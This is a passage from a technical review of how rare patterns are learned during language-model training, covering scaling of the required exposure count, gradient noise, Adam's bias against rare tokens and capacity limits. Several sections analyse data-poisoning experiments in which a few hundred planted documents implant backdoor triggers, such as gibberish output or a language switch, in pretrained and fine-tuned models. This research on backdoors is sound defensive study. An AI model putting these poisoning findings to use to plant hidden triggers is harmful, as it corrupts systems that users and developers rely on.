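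Research unrelated to attacks or privacy also provides graded evidence. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) examines how a low-precision number format slows the learning of rare facts. Models were trained on biographies either in a purely synthetic stream or among natural text, and they needed more exposures to learn the facts in natural text. The harm from low precision was greatest where recall rose most steeply with the number of exposures. By the end of training, this point was at 2 to 4 exposures in the synthetic data and at 32 in natural text. The surrounding data can therefore change the number of exposures needed by roughly a factor of ten. But natural text differs from a synthetic stream in kind as well as in amount, so the comparison can't be used to estimate β.

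### What the counts imply for β

Neither group reports β, but their published counts put an upper limit on it. In the main poisoning runs, the required count was above 100 and no higher than 250 in both the smallest and the largest model, so it grew by a factor of at most 2.5. Compute-optimal data grew from 12 billion to 260 billion tokens, a factor of about 22, so β is below log 2.5 / log 22, or about 0.30. The same calculation gives the following limits for the other experiments.

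| Experiment | Growth in data | Model size | Required count | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning in pretraining, 600M to 13B parameters | 22-fold | grew 22-fold | between 100 and 250 at both ends | below about 0.30, if model size has no effect |
| Poisoning in pretraining, 600M or 2B parameters | 4-fold | fixed | between 100 and 250 at both ends | below about 0.66 |
| Fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100-fold | fixed | between 50 and 90 at all sizes | at most about 0.13 |
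| Fine-tuning in the 161 later runs | 4-fold | fixed | roughly 750 to 1,000 | below about 0.2 |
| Memorization, 8B parameters | 5-fold | fixed | higher in the larger corpus | above 0 |

All the upper limits assume that the true threshold moved as far as the tested counts allow, so the actual β may well be lower and could even be slightly negative.

Souly and colleagues acknowledge that the growth in model size could have offset some of the harm from the additional clean data, so the limit of 0.30 may be less strict than it looks. Hubble gives an idea of how large the offset might be. In it, Wei and colleagues tested how well a model's loss distinguishes texts it has seen from similar texts it hasn't, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For passages from little-known books in the 500-billion-token corpus, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.732 after 16 copies, and the 1-billion-parameter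 model needed 64 copies to score 0.730. Interpolating between the published scores for the other texts suggests that the smaller model needed about three times as many copies for biographies and up to eight times as many for test questions.

Suppose model size helped as much with the gibberish trigger as with book passages, so that each sevenfold increase in parameters cut the number of exposures needed to a quarter. The 13-billion-parameter model would then need about a ninth as many documents as the 600-million-parameter one. If dilution had no effect, somewhere between 11 and 28 documents would have been enough for the largest model, but 100 failed. So either model size matters much less for this trigger than for book passages, or the larger corpus cancelled most of the advantage. For the two effects to cancel exactly, β would have to be about 0.7, give or take about 0.3 because the threshold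 is only known to lie between 100 and 250 documents.

The runs with half and double the data were the right way to distinguish these possibilities, but the tested counts were too widely spaced to settle the question on their own. If the required count had doubled from 120 to 240 as the data grew fourfold (a β of 0.5), 100 documents would still have failed in both corpora and 250 would still have worked. At that β, Hubble's larger corpus would need about 2.2 times as many copies, so dilution would have a substantial effect.

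The training curves, however, make it unlikely that the required count doubled. If it had, the models with more data would have needed about twice as many planted documents before they started producing gibberish, and the runs with 500 documents should have shown this. Instead, the models' results overlapped throughout. The amount of other data and the size of the model therefore probably made little difference to how the trigger was learned. The fine-tuning results agree with this, although a finished model may learn a new rule more easily than one that is still learning the language. Hubble's finding is therefore an exception that needs an explanation, even if the two studies don't formally contradict each other.

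### What could explain the difference

Part of the difference between the results may come from how the researchers measured success. A pass mark hides small differences between models that are far above it. In the poisoning runs with 250 or 500 documents, perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training, over four times the pass mark, so a somewhat weaker effect in a larger corpus would still have counted as a success. A graded measure, such as the loss on a passage, can show a slight weakening at any count unless it too has reached its limit. In Hubble's test of seen against unseen texts, both 500-billion-token models scored at or very near the maximum of 1 after 256 copies. Comparing them only at 256 copies would have suggested that model size doesn't matter, but the scores at 16 copies clearly show that it does.

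The length of training is another possible explanation, since models gradually forget inserted texts once they stop seeing them. The runs did not differ much in length relative to model size. The 8-billion-parameter Hubble models saw about 12 and 60 tokens per parameter, and the fixed-size poisoning runs covered 10 to 40. But the longest of those poisoning runs had about 80 billion tokens, fewer than Hubble's smaller corpus. Slow forgetting between exposures could be negligible in the shorter runs and noticeable over 500 billion tokens. The 13-billion-parameter model learned the trigger over 260 billion tokens, but its size could have hidden any forgetting.

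The patterns also differ in how much the model has to learn. The gibberish trigger requires a single change of behaviour, and every planted document reinforces that same change. The gibberish is random, so the model doesn't have to reproduce any particular string. A passage of 1,000 characters, by contrast, contains a long series of specific choices, and the biographies in Hubble include details such as an email address and a random identifier. The model has to learn each text separately, and copies of one text help it learn only the general style of the others.

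The two studies count different kinds of exposure. The 250 planted documents were different texts that shared a rule, while Hubble's 256 copies were identical. In another experiment, Wei and colleagues replaced the copies of each biography with paraphrases. At high counts, this made the 8-billion-parameter model better at recalling personal details from the name alone. When the model was given the rest of the biography, its accuracy on a multiple-choice test fell from 100% to 89%. Varied exposures seem to help a model learn what the texts have in common but make it somewhat worse at learning their exact wording. However, models that had seen only paraphrases of questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, answered the originals no better than chance.

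Some details within a document are harder to learn than others. Given only a person's name and nationality, the models had to choose the person's other details from a list. At high copy counts they were almost perfect on most details but chose the right occupation less than half the time. The occupation appeared exactly as often as the rest of the biography, in the same corpus, so neither count nor share can explain the difference.

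Some behaviours may need more than 250 documents. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a more complicated behaviour in models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. With 250 documents they saw no effect at any model size, and with 2,500 the behaviour appeared on at most 1.4% of test prompts. Most of these low-dose results come from single runs, and the researchers measured them after several later stages of training on clean data, so a failure could mean that the model never learned the behaviour or that it lost it afterwards. A high threshold would also be compatible with the count claim. If a behaviour needed 50,000 documents in every corpus, whatever its size, β would still be 0. Testing this would require finding the threshold for the complicated behaviour in corpora of different sizes while keeping the model the same.

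### Whether the other data competes

The explanation that best fits the end-point argument is that the added data interfered with learning Hubble's texts but not the trigger, because ordinary text doesn't contain the trigger. A book passage consists of ordinary words in ordinary combinations, so other documents contain many of the same phrases with different continuations, and a larger corpus has more of these documents. Training on them shifts the model's predictions away from the inserted passage, even though the passage itself appears nowhere else.

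If so, the kind of text that dilutes a passage should matter. In Hubble, Wei and colleagues inserted passages from popular books and from books that few people download. They expected passages from the popular books to be easier to memorize because the rest of the corpus discusses those books more. The 1-billion-parameter models showed no noticeable difference, and the 8-billion-parameter models showed only a slight one. The result is only weak evidence about direct competition, because the comparison concerned how much the corpus discusses a book, not how much text begins like one of its passages and continues differently.

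The fine-tuning experiments with Llama are more relevant to this question. For every planted example, Souly and colleagues included one harmful request without the trigger, which the model was supposed to refuse. These requests were the examples most likely to compete with the planted behaviour. Because the two were always equal in number, enlarging the dataset a hundredfold added only harmless requests. The planted behaviour's share of the whole dataset fell, but its share of the harmful requests stayed at one half. If competition is what matters, we would expect the required number of planted examples to stay constant under these conditions.

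Pallakonda and colleagues did vary the competing data. Their ordinary examples were requests of the same kind but without the trigger, and the model was supposed to respond to them normally. Adding more of these did not raise the number of planted examples needed to teach the behaviour. However, when the planted examples outnumbered the ordinary ones, the models often showed the behaviour without the trigger. The number of planted examples therefore determined whether a model learned the behaviour, while the balance between the two kinds of example affected whether it learned to show it only when the trigger was present. The ordinary examples could hardly interfere with learning the behaviour itself, because the trigger distinguished the two situations.

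None of these experiments increased only the amount of directly conflicting text. It's also uncertain how far the theory applies at the shares that matter most for security. Halder and colleagues present formulas for the end-point of training that predict an effect proportional to share, but they say the behaviour of language models at very small shares needs more experiments. Competition is a plausible explanation of why dilution reduced learning of Hubble's texts but apparently not of the trigger, though forgetting over a longer run could produce the same difference.

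## Does gradient noise drown out rare patterns?

The argument for a constant required count used the gradient of the expected loss, but a real update uses the gradient of one batch. The random difference between the two is called gradient noise. One exposure to a rare pattern adds a small term to an average over hundreds or thousands of examples, most of which push the parameters in unrelated directions. If those examples outweigh the exposure, diluting the pattern with more of them should make it harder to learn, even if none of the added text contradicts it.

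### A square-root law

In plain gradient descent, an exposure to a rare pattern pushes the parameters in some direction by an amount g, and any other example gives a random push of typical size σ along the same direction. In a batch of B examples with one exposure, averaging shrinks the exposure's push to g/B. The random pushes partly cancel, which leaves noise of typical size σ/√B. If g equals σ, the noise is about 23 times as large as the exposure's contribution in a batch of 512 examples, and 64 times as large in a batch of 4,096.

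This looks hopeless for the pattern, but signal and noise build up differently. Exposures all push the same way, so n of them move the parameters by

signal = nηg/B

where η is the learning rate. The noise pushes at random, so over T updates it produces a random walk, whose typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps:

noise = ησ√(T/B)

The ratio of the two is

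signal / noise = n g / (σ√(TB))

TB is the total number of examples processed, D. If the model shows the pattern once the ratio reaches some value r, then

required count = rσ√D / g

The required number of exposures grows with the square root of the amount of data (β = 1/2), so a corpus 100 times as large requires ten times as many exposures. Batch size doesn't affect the result, because a larger batch dilutes each exposure more but also means fewer noisy updates. The learning rate doesn't affect it either, because it scales signal and noise equally.

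This simplified model treats g and σ as constants and the noise in successive updates as independent, and it ignores anything that pulls the parameters back. It applies only to patterns for which noise is the limiting factor. A pattern also needs enough exposures to move the parameters far enough, which is cB/η by the earlier formula, and the number it needs overall is the larger of the two requirements.

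The learning rate helps tell the two requirements apart. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000 examples, raising the learning rate 16-fold cut the number of planted examples needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. That number would have stayed the same if noise had been the only obstacle, and fallen 16-fold if distance had been. In the same series, which used a batch size of 1, the number needed stayed between 50 and 90 as the dataset grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, whereas a β of 1/2 would have raised it tenfold.

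### Why the exponent can be lower

Only noise along the pattern's own direction can hide the pattern, and other examples may add little noise in that direction. The largest poisoning run used 260 billion tokens, equivalent to about 155 million documents of the average planted length. By the formula above, 250 exposures match the noise only if g is about 50 times σ. That ratio need not be surprising, because there is little reason for ordinary documents to push along the trigger's direction as hard as planted ones do.

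A model with d parameters can change in d independent directions, and a gradient pointing in a random direction typically has only about 1/√d of its length along any one of them. For 13 billion parameters, this is about 1/114,000. If ordinary gradients were random in this sense and had the same length as the planted ones, the signal from 250 documents would be more than 2,000 times as large as the noise. The true ratio must be lower because real gradients aren't random. Texts share words and grammar, so their gradients tend to affect the same parameters.

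This calculation also shows how increasing model size could hide an effect of noise. If σ falls as 1/√d while the data grows in proportion to d, as in compute-optimal training, the two changes cancel, and the required count would be the same at every scale even if β were 1/2 for a model of fixed size.

Some evidence suggests that overlap between examples affects how much class frequency matters. In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and three colleagues note that gradient descent fits rare and common classes equally fast if all the examples are close to orthogonal, meaning that they have almost no direction in common, because the model then learns each example independently. *On the Performance of Differentially Private Optimization with Heavy-Tail Class Imbalance* (2025) fine-tuned the output layer of a pretrained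 GPT-2 model and conjectures, without measuring it, that pretraining had made the examples more orthogonal, which would weaken the influence of class frequency.

A random walk also stops growing if something pulls it back. Suppose the loss on the ordinary data has curvature h along the pattern's direction. After roughly 1/(ηh) updates, the noise levels off at

noise = σ√(η / (2hB))

and further training does not increase it. Moreover, h and σ are related. Consider a single yes-or-no prediction, such as whether a certain token comes next, and suppose the model gives it the correct probability q. The gradient of the loss with respect to the token's logit (its raw score before conversion to a probability) is q − 1 when the token comes and q when it doesn't. Its variance is therefore q(1 − q), which is also the second derivative of the loss. Thus σ² = h, and the noise never exceeds about √(η/(2B)),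 however long training lasts. The same identity holds in every direction for a model whose probabilities match the data exactly, and roughly for one whose probabilities nearly do.

Ordinary text therefore makes little noise in the nearly flat directions, where, by the end-point argument, the number of exposures decides whether the network learns a rare pattern. Where ordinary data pulls strongly, that pull limits the noise, but the pattern's share of the loss decides the outcome there anyway. On this account, dilution does more harm through the pull of ordinary data than through its noise.

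### The gradient noise scale

In 2018, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a way to measure how noisy training is, in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*. They defined the gradient noise scale as the variance of single-example gradients, summed over all parameters, divided by the squared length of the average gradient:

B_noise = variance / (average gradient)²

It is roughly the batch size at which noise and signal are equally strong. In their model, with the learning rate tuned for each batch size, reaching a given loss takes

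updates = S × (1 + B_noise/B)

examples = E × (1 + B/B_noise)

where S and E are the smallest possible numbers of updates and examples. A batch far below the noise scale uses almost no more examples than necessary but takes many updates. A batch far above it saves few updates and wastes examples. Engineers call the batch size around which this trade-off turns the critical batch size.

The noise scale of the whole loss reflects mainly the common patterns, but the same calculation works for one rare pattern with share p. Along its direction the average gradient is pg. The variance has one part from chance differences in how often the pattern turns up, about pg², and another from all the other examples, σ². The pattern's own noise scale is therefore

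B_noise = 1/p + σ² / (p²g²)

The noise scale is at least 1/p, where p is the pattern's share of the examples, even when other examples add no noise. In the Olmo example, the sentence has a share of one in 2.9 million, so the noise scale is at least 2.9 million sequences, while the batch is only 512. By the formula for examples, a batch that small wastes less than 0.02% of them. A very high noise scale therefore means that learning takes many updates, but it doesn't indicate that exposures are wasted.

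The two parts of the formula also correspond to the two possible values of β. In McCandlish and colleagues' model, E equals S times the noise scale. If S is the same for every pattern, the 1/p part makes the data needed grow as 1/p, which is a constant number of exposures. The other part makes it grow as 1/p², so the number of exposures grows as the square root of the data. (In practice S isn't the same for every pattern, because one learning rate has to serve them all.)

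### How Adam treats rare gradients

To rescale its steps, Adam keeps two running averages for every parameter, m of recent gradients and v of their squares:

v ← γv + (1 − γ) × gradient²

change in parameter = −η × m / √v

The constant γ sets how long the average remembers. With γ = 0.95, its memory is about 20 updates.

The effect of this on a rare pattern depends on how many other examples use the parameter. If many do, v stays almost constant, so Adam divides signal and noise by the same number, and the square-root law doesn't change. If only the rare pattern uses the parameter, v has shrunk to almost nothing by the next exposure. The size of the step then doesn't depend on the size of the gradient, as in sign descent. It is about η/√(1 − γ), or 4.5η with γ = 0.95, ignoring the averaging in m.

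Kunstner and colleagues argue that this is a large part of why Adam outperforms plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on text. They trained a small GPT-2 model on Wikipedia text and divided the tokens by frequency into ten groups, each about a tenth of the data. SGD made little or no progress on the rarest groups, while Adam made progress on all of them. To show that frequency was responsible, they gave an image dataset the same kind of imbalance. They kept its ten original classes, with about 5,000 images each, and added about 10,000 new classes of five images each, marked by a barcode in the corner. Gradient descent learned almost nothing about the new classes, which made up half the data, but Adam learned them.

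In the image experiment they computed each gradient over the whole dataset, so there was no gradient noise at all. Noise therefore can't be the reason why gradient descent is slow on rare classes. The paper's theory points to the speed argument instead. In an idealized case where classes share no features, it proves that under gradient descent with very small steps the loss on class k falls in proportion to

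1 / (πₖt)

where πₖ is the class's frequency and t is training time. The loss depends only on the product of frequency and time, which is to say on the exposure count. Under sign descent, the loss falls exponentially at a rate that doesn't depend on frequency, so rarer classes need fewer exposures.

Yadav, Xie and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefit of SignGD*, simplify the problem further, to a model that learns only how often each token occurs. They confirm Kunstner and Bach's result that the number of updates gradient descent needs with a fixed step size grows almost in proportion to the vocabulary size d. Sign descent needs only about (log d)² updates in this model, apart from smaller factors. These results use exact gradients, and small batches can reverse the advantage. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, sign descent ended with a higher loss than SGD at batch sizes of 64 and 1,024, and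 a lower one at 32,768. Sign descent is more vulnerable to noise because it takes a full step even when chance determines the sign of the gradient.

Batch size had a similar influence in larger models. In *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026) compared Adam and SGD on text, images, genomes and graphs, keeping the number of training examples fixed and tuning the learning rate and momentum for each batch size. As the batch grew, the advantage generally shifted from SGD to Adam. Adam also had an advantage on a genome dataset with only five tokens of nearly equal frequency, so rare classes can't be the whole explanation. The researchers measured average loss, which doesn't show how well the models learned individual rare patterns.

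Lezane, Bachoc and colleagues (2026), in *On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning*, trained a small GPT-2 model and separately measured the loss on the rarest 5% of tokens. With SGD, this loss rose throughout the experiment. It rose at first and then fell with AdamW, a common variant of Adam, and with Muon, an optimizer that evens out the update across the directions of a weight matrix.

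Their theory, too, leaves out noise. It gives an upper limit on how long training goes on before an update can favour some minority of the data at the majority's expense. This limit grows as 1/ψ² for gradient descent and as 1/ψ for sign descent, where ψ is roughly the minority's share multiplied by the strength of its gradients. If learning times followed these limits, a pattern with a tenth of the share would need ten times as many exposures under gradient descent and the same number under sign descent. Gradient descent would then have a β of 1/2 even without noise. But the limits describe unfavourable cases, and they apply to when the majority stops dominating the updates, which isn't the same as when a given pattern is learned. In two regression experiments, the ratio of gradient descent's time to sign descent's grew as 1/ψ^0.90 and 1/ψ^0.37, whereas the ratio of the limits grows as 1/ψ.

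Adam can also work against rare tokens. The argument for a full-sized step depended on nothing changing the parameter between exposures, but a token's logit gets a gradient at every position. The gradient pushes the logit down slightly when another token comes next and up strongly when the token itself does. Under SGD, these pushes balance when the predicted probability equals the token's true frequency. Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, shows that Adam-like methods upset this balance. The running average v is highest just after the token has appeared, so it shrinks the large upward step. As v then decays, the small downward gradients produce larger steps.

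For RMSProp, which is Adam without the averaging in m, Kar calculates where the balance ends up if a token appears at regular intervals. The predicted probability, as a fraction of the true frequency, approaches

κ / (2(e^(κ/2) − 1))

where κ is the gap between appearances divided by the optimizer's memory, both counted in updates. If the gap equals the memory, the token ends up at 77% of its true frequency. With a gap five times as long it ends up at 22%, and with one ten times as long at 3%. A lower learning rate doesn't help, because it shrinks the upward and downward steps alike. When tokens appeared at random intervals in simulations, the bias at long gaps was worse than the formula predicts. In a small language model trained on artificial data with known probabilities, optimizers with this bias also fitted those probabilities less well.

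Dilution can therefore also matter because adding data lengthens the gaps between exposures. Large batches reduce the problem. With γ = 0.95 and batches of 4,096 tokens, the gap exceeds the memory for any token rarer than about one in 80,000. With the Olmo run's batches of 4.2 million tokens and the same γ, it would do so only for tokens rarer than about one in 84 million. Many facts and phrases are rarer than that, but the bias arises only if ordinary text keeps pushing against the pattern between exposures, and such text should push much less against the response to a trigger phrase that appears nowhere else.

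### Is the unit the example or the update?

Under plain gradient descent, two exposures in the same batch change the weights about as much as two in separate batches. Under Adam they may not, because doubling a batch's gradient doesn't necessarily double the step. If learning depends on how many updates contain the pattern, putting many exposures into one batch wastes most of them.

Souly and colleagues tested this with the half-trained Pythia model and the trigger that switches its output from English to German. Each batch held 1,024 examples. Planted examples made up 10%, 25% or 50% of each batch that contained them, or about 100, 260 or 510 examples, and these batches came at every update, every second update or every fifth. The number of planted examples the model needed rose with their density in the batch but didn't depend on the spacing between batches. Souly and colleagues suggest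 that the model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on planted data.

If only updates counted, raising the density from 10% to 50% would raise the number of examples needed fivefold and leave the number of updates unchanged. If only examples counted, the number of updates would fall to a fifth. Souly and colleagues report that the denser batches needed slightly fewer updates, which puts the result between the two and closer to counting updates. But updates can't be the only unit. The Pythia models that trained on batches of nothing but planted examples learned the same trigger in four updates, while GPT-3.5 Turbo, with a single example per batch, needed 50 to 90. (The models and learning rates differed, so this comparison is only rough.)

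Adam would produce such an intermediate result, and so would any method that limits the size of a step. A simpler explanation also applies to plain gradient descent. All the gradients in a batch are computed with the same parameters, so the gradient from the five-hundredth near-identical example mostly repeats those from the first few. When the examples are spread over successive updates, each update can correct errors left by the previous one. In terms of the noise scale, a batch with hundreds of near-identical examples is too large for that pattern, even if it is far too small for the rest of the data.

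In ordinary pretraining, it hardly matters whether we count the examples of a rare pattern or the updates that contain them. A few hundred documents scattered over tens of thousands of updates rarely share a batch, so the two counts are nearly equal. Souly and colleagues likewise expect that the packing effect won't arise in realistic attacks.

Batch size can still matter when every exposure has a batch to itself. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion parameters on 83 billion tokens, 2% of them from old books, and repeated certain passages up to 128 times. They varied the batch from 60 to 240 sequences of 8,192 tokens but kept the total amount of text the same, so the number of updates fell from 170,005 to 42,501. To measure recall, they gave the model the beginning of a passage and scored how much of the next 500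 tokens it reproduced, from 0 to 1. Larger batches improved recall by up to 0.15 for passages repeated more than 32 times.

None of the simple formulas predicts this. The square-root law depends only on the number of exposures and the total data, which were the same in all the runs. Plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate predicts the opposite, because each exposure has a quarter of the effect in a batch four times as large. A need for more updates on the pattern doesn't explain it either. If the copies were scattered at random, even 128 of them would almost always have fallen into separate batches, so the number of updates containing a passage was about the same in every run.

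Xu and colleagues suggest that the noise of small batches acts as a regularizer, which keeps a model from adapting too closely to individual texts. But their runs differed in more than noise. The models trained with larger batches were worse in general, with perplexity on held-out text rising from 18.7 for the smallest batch to 22.9 for the largest. Larger batches also meant fewer updates between exposures. A passage with 128 copies came up about once every 1,330 updates with the smallest batch and once every 330 with the largest, so the model had fewer updates in which to forget it. This interpretation is consistent with Chang and colleagues' finding that models trained with larger batches forget new facts more slowly.

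## Can a model be too small to learn a rare pattern, however often it sees it?

The formulas for learning speed and gradient noise assume that a network has room for the pattern and only needs enough exposures to it. But a network's parameters can hold only a finite amount of information, and a corpus of trillions of tokens contains far more. A network that can't store everything lowers its average loss most by storing the patterns that reduce the loss most per bit, and a rare pattern may never be one of them. Gu and colleagues developed this argument and tested it, and their experiments are the clearest case in which the number of exposures doesn't decide whether a network learns a pattern. However, the same argument implies that if models grow along with their data, the number of exposures needed stays nearly constant.

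### How much a model can store

A fact contains as many bits as it takes to single it out from the alternatives. A birth city drawn from 200 equally likely ones contains log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used this to measure model capacity. They invented people with about 47.6 bits of random attributes each, such as birth date, university and employer, and trained models only on these people's biographies. From the loss on the names and attributes, they calculated how many bits each model must have stored.

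After 1,000 exposures to each person, models of 1 million to 500 million parameters stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. After 100 exposures, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model can store 14 billion bits, which is more than Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate for the English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on sequences of random tokens instead. Nothing in such a sequence helps to predict the rest, so a model can lower its loss only by memorizing. Models with up to 20 million parameters stored about 3.6 bits per parameter, and training on more sequences didn't raise the total further. Doubling the precision of the parameters from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. On ordinary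 text, models memorized individual passages until their capacity was full and then relied more on general patterns. The later conference version, *How much can language models memorize?*, also gives the figure of about 3.6 bits per parameter.

Both measurements are lower bounds, because better training might have stored more. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, argue that earlier estimates were too low because the models were trained and tuned too little. They trained very small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to reproduce random facts without error, with up to 40,000 exposures per fact. The necessary width (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token) grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. But the table that holds these lists also grew with the dataset, and the logarithmic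 law leaves that growth out, so the result doesn't show that each parameter can hold ever more bits. For a pattern that appears a few hundred times in a corpus, the figures for 100 to 1,000 exposures are more relevant.

### What is worth storing

Gu and colleagues treat a fully trained model as the solution to a knapsack problem, which is to fill a bag of limited size with the items that give the most value for their weight. The weight of a piece of knowledge is the number of bits needed to store it, and its value is how much it reduces the average loss.

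For a random fact the calculation is short. Suppose the fact contains H bits and comes up in a fraction f of all predictions. A model that doesn't know the fact has to guess, which costs it H bits of loss each time (measuring loss with logarithms to base 2). Storing the fact takes H bits of capacity and lowers the average loss by fH, so

loss saved per bit = fH / H = f

The H cancels. A random fact is worth its frequency per bit, whether it is a birth month or a passport number.

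Web text is different because it repays capacity at a falling rate. The first bits go to grammar and common words, which help with almost every prediction, and later bits go to things that matter less and less often. Experiments usually find that the loss falls as a power law in model size. If M is the capacity spent on web text, then

loss on web text = C + A / M^α

where C, A and α are constants. The saving from one more bit is the slope of this curve, αA / M^(1+α). When facts make up a small part of the data, the best use of the capacity is to store a fact only if its frequency exceeds that slope. The threshold frequency is therefore

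f ∝ 1 / M^(1+α)

Gu and colleagues prove a theorem about the switch from learning nothing to learning everything. A share r of the data consists of equally common random facts, the rest is web text, and neither part contains information about the other. Let M₀ be the capacity at which one more bit saves as much loss on web text as it would on the facts, and let H_total be the information in all the facts together. For the best possible learner with capacity M:

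- if M is at most M₀, its loss on the facts is no better than guessing;
- if M is at least M₀ + H_total, it knows all of them.

Between these two points, all additional capacity goes to the facts, because each bit spent on them still lowers the loss by f, while a bit spent on web text now lowers it by less. If H_total is small compared with M₀, the switch looks sudden. Without the web text there is no switch, and the loss on the facts falls linearly as capacity grows.

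M₀ depends on how valuable the facts are, not on whether they would fit in the model. A model might have room for all of them many times over and still do best by ignoring them. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) makes the related argument that the memory available for random facts is orders of magnitude smaller than the parameter count because structured knowledge crowds them out.

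The theorem describes the best learner possible with limited capacity, but actual training may not produce it. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) analyses a simpler network that learns a rule from most of its examples and has to memorize random labels for the rest. With enough excess capacity the network can do both, but regularization and the choice of nonlinearity also affect how it divides its capacity between them. The threshold may therefore depend on these choices as well as on size.

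### Biographies mixed with web text

Gu and colleagues trained models with the Pythia architecture, from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on a mix of invented biographies and educational web pages. Each biography states five random attributes in varied wording, and a model counts as having learned an attribute if it correctly completes a sentence about that person. The attributes contain about 46 bits per person, or about 15 million bits for the 320,000 biographies in the main dataset. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 70 million parameters could hold over nine times as much.

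After 32 billion tokens, this model's accuracy was 0.4% when biographies made up 20% of the tokens, no better than guessing. It was 7.3% at a share of 30% and 58.1% at 45%. In larger models, accuracy began to rise at lower shares. At a fixed share, accuracy stayed near zero up to some model size and then rose quickly with size to above 60%.

In one set of runs, the number of exposures stayed constant and only the amount of web text changed, so these runs directly test dilution at a fixed model size. Each biography has about 100 tokens, so each appeared about 400 times in every run.

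| Share of biographies | Total training tokens | Exposures per biography | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 billion | about 400 | 87.1% |
| 40% | 32 billion | about 400 | 39.7% |
| 20% | 64 billion | about 400 | 0.5% |

More exposures didn't help at the lowest share. Gu and colleagues extended the 20% run to 512 billion tokens, and accuracy was still near zero after the model had seen each biography about 3,000 times. The accuracy of a model with 410 million parameters also stayed near zero at a 20% share, after about 200 exposures to each of 1.28 million biographies. This second result is weaker evidence on its own, since 200 exposures might be too few.

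The training times give an estimate of β. For shares between 30% and 55%, the number of updates that the 70-million-parameter model needed to reach 40% accuracy grew roughly as (1/share)^3.84. The exposure count is proportional to the share times the number of updates, so it grew roughly as (1/share)^2.84. This gives a β of about 2.84/3.84, or 0.74. At still lower shares, the training time grew faster than this power law, which brings β closer to 1. The general trends held when the researchers varied the batch size fourfold, the peak learning rate sixteenfold, and the learning-rate schedule. They conclude that how often a biography appears per token matters, rather than how often it appears per update.

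If frequency per fact decides, a model should learn more from fewer biographies when their total share of the training data is fixed. Gu and colleagues tested this with the 410-million-parameter model, keeping the biographies' share at 20% and the training at 32 billion tokens. Accuracy was at the level of guessing with all 1.28 million biographies, 1.2% with 800,000, and 39.8% with a random 720,000. These scores appear to be out of the full 1.28 million, because with a quarter of the biographies no attribute scored above 25%. Each of the 720,000 had appeared about 89 times, yet 200 exposures per biography had not been enough in the longer run on the full set, so a fixed required count can't explain the difference. The model and the biographies' total share were the same in both runs.

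The same remedy worked on real Wikipedia biographies, where discarding half quadrupled the number of birth dates the model learned. Restating the facts in a compact form, which roughly tripled how often each one appeared, raised the number about twentyfold. *Cram Less to Fit More* (Ye, Feldman and Talwar, 2026) presents a more selective method that uses the training loss to limit the number of facts and even out their frequencies. With this method, a 110-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia text memorized 1.3 times as many facts as before, matching a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on all the data.

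The results for the largest models are harder to interpret. Gu and colleagues saw a similar jump in accuracy as they raised the share for models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, but they trained these on only 2 billion and 1 billion tokens, respectively, and on small sets of biographies. The theory concerns fully trained models. The larger model was trained on only about one token for every seven parameters, so it was probably nowhere near its capacity limit, and the jump may reflect a lack of exposures.

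### The threshold frequency and model size

To measure how the threshold changes with model size, Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups, with frequencies that followed a power law, and made them 1% of the training data. Going from the most common group to the rarest, they found the first one on which a model's accuracy fell below 80%. The frequency of that group was proportional to 1/M^1.152, where M is model size. The loss on web text gave an α of about 0.283, so the theory predicts an exponent of about 1.283. The measured exponent supports the capacity argument because it is above 1 and fairly close to the prediction. A falling threshold alone would be weak evidence, since larger models learn from fewer exposures anyway.

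Finished models show a similar pattern. Gu and colleagues tested several families of open models on questions about entities in Wikipedia, using page views as a substitute for frequency in the training data. The popularity an entity needed for a model to answer correctly fell roughly as a power law in model size, though the slope differed between families. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested many models on 1,400 factual questions graded by obscurity. Across 93 open models from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose in proportion to the logarithm of size. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, even though small models have improved greatly at reasoning. This is what we'd expect if better training can fit skills, but not arbitrary facts, into fewer parameters.

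These surveys can't separate capacity from other advantages of size. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found that larger models recall less-cited research papers, but it notes that a causal test would require pretraining experiments that vary frequency independently of capacity.

### When extra exposures do help

Allen-Zhu and Li also diluted their biographies, but got a different result. Seven eighths of the tokens came from "junk", the biographies of 100 million other invented people, most of whom appeared once or never. After 100 exposures to each useful biography, models stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge as after 100 exposures without junk. But the gap narrowed to threefold after 300 exposures and to 1.3-fold after 1,000.

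The knapsack account explains why the model eventually learned the useful biographies. In a dataset with 200,000 useful people, each appeared about 71 times as often as each person in the junk, so storing a useful biography reduced the loss about 71 times as much per bit of capacity. The best learner would ignore the junk altogether. Web text, by contrast, contains regularities that a model can keep predicting better as it devotes more capacity to them, so a small model can use its capacity for those instead of storing biographies, however long it trains.

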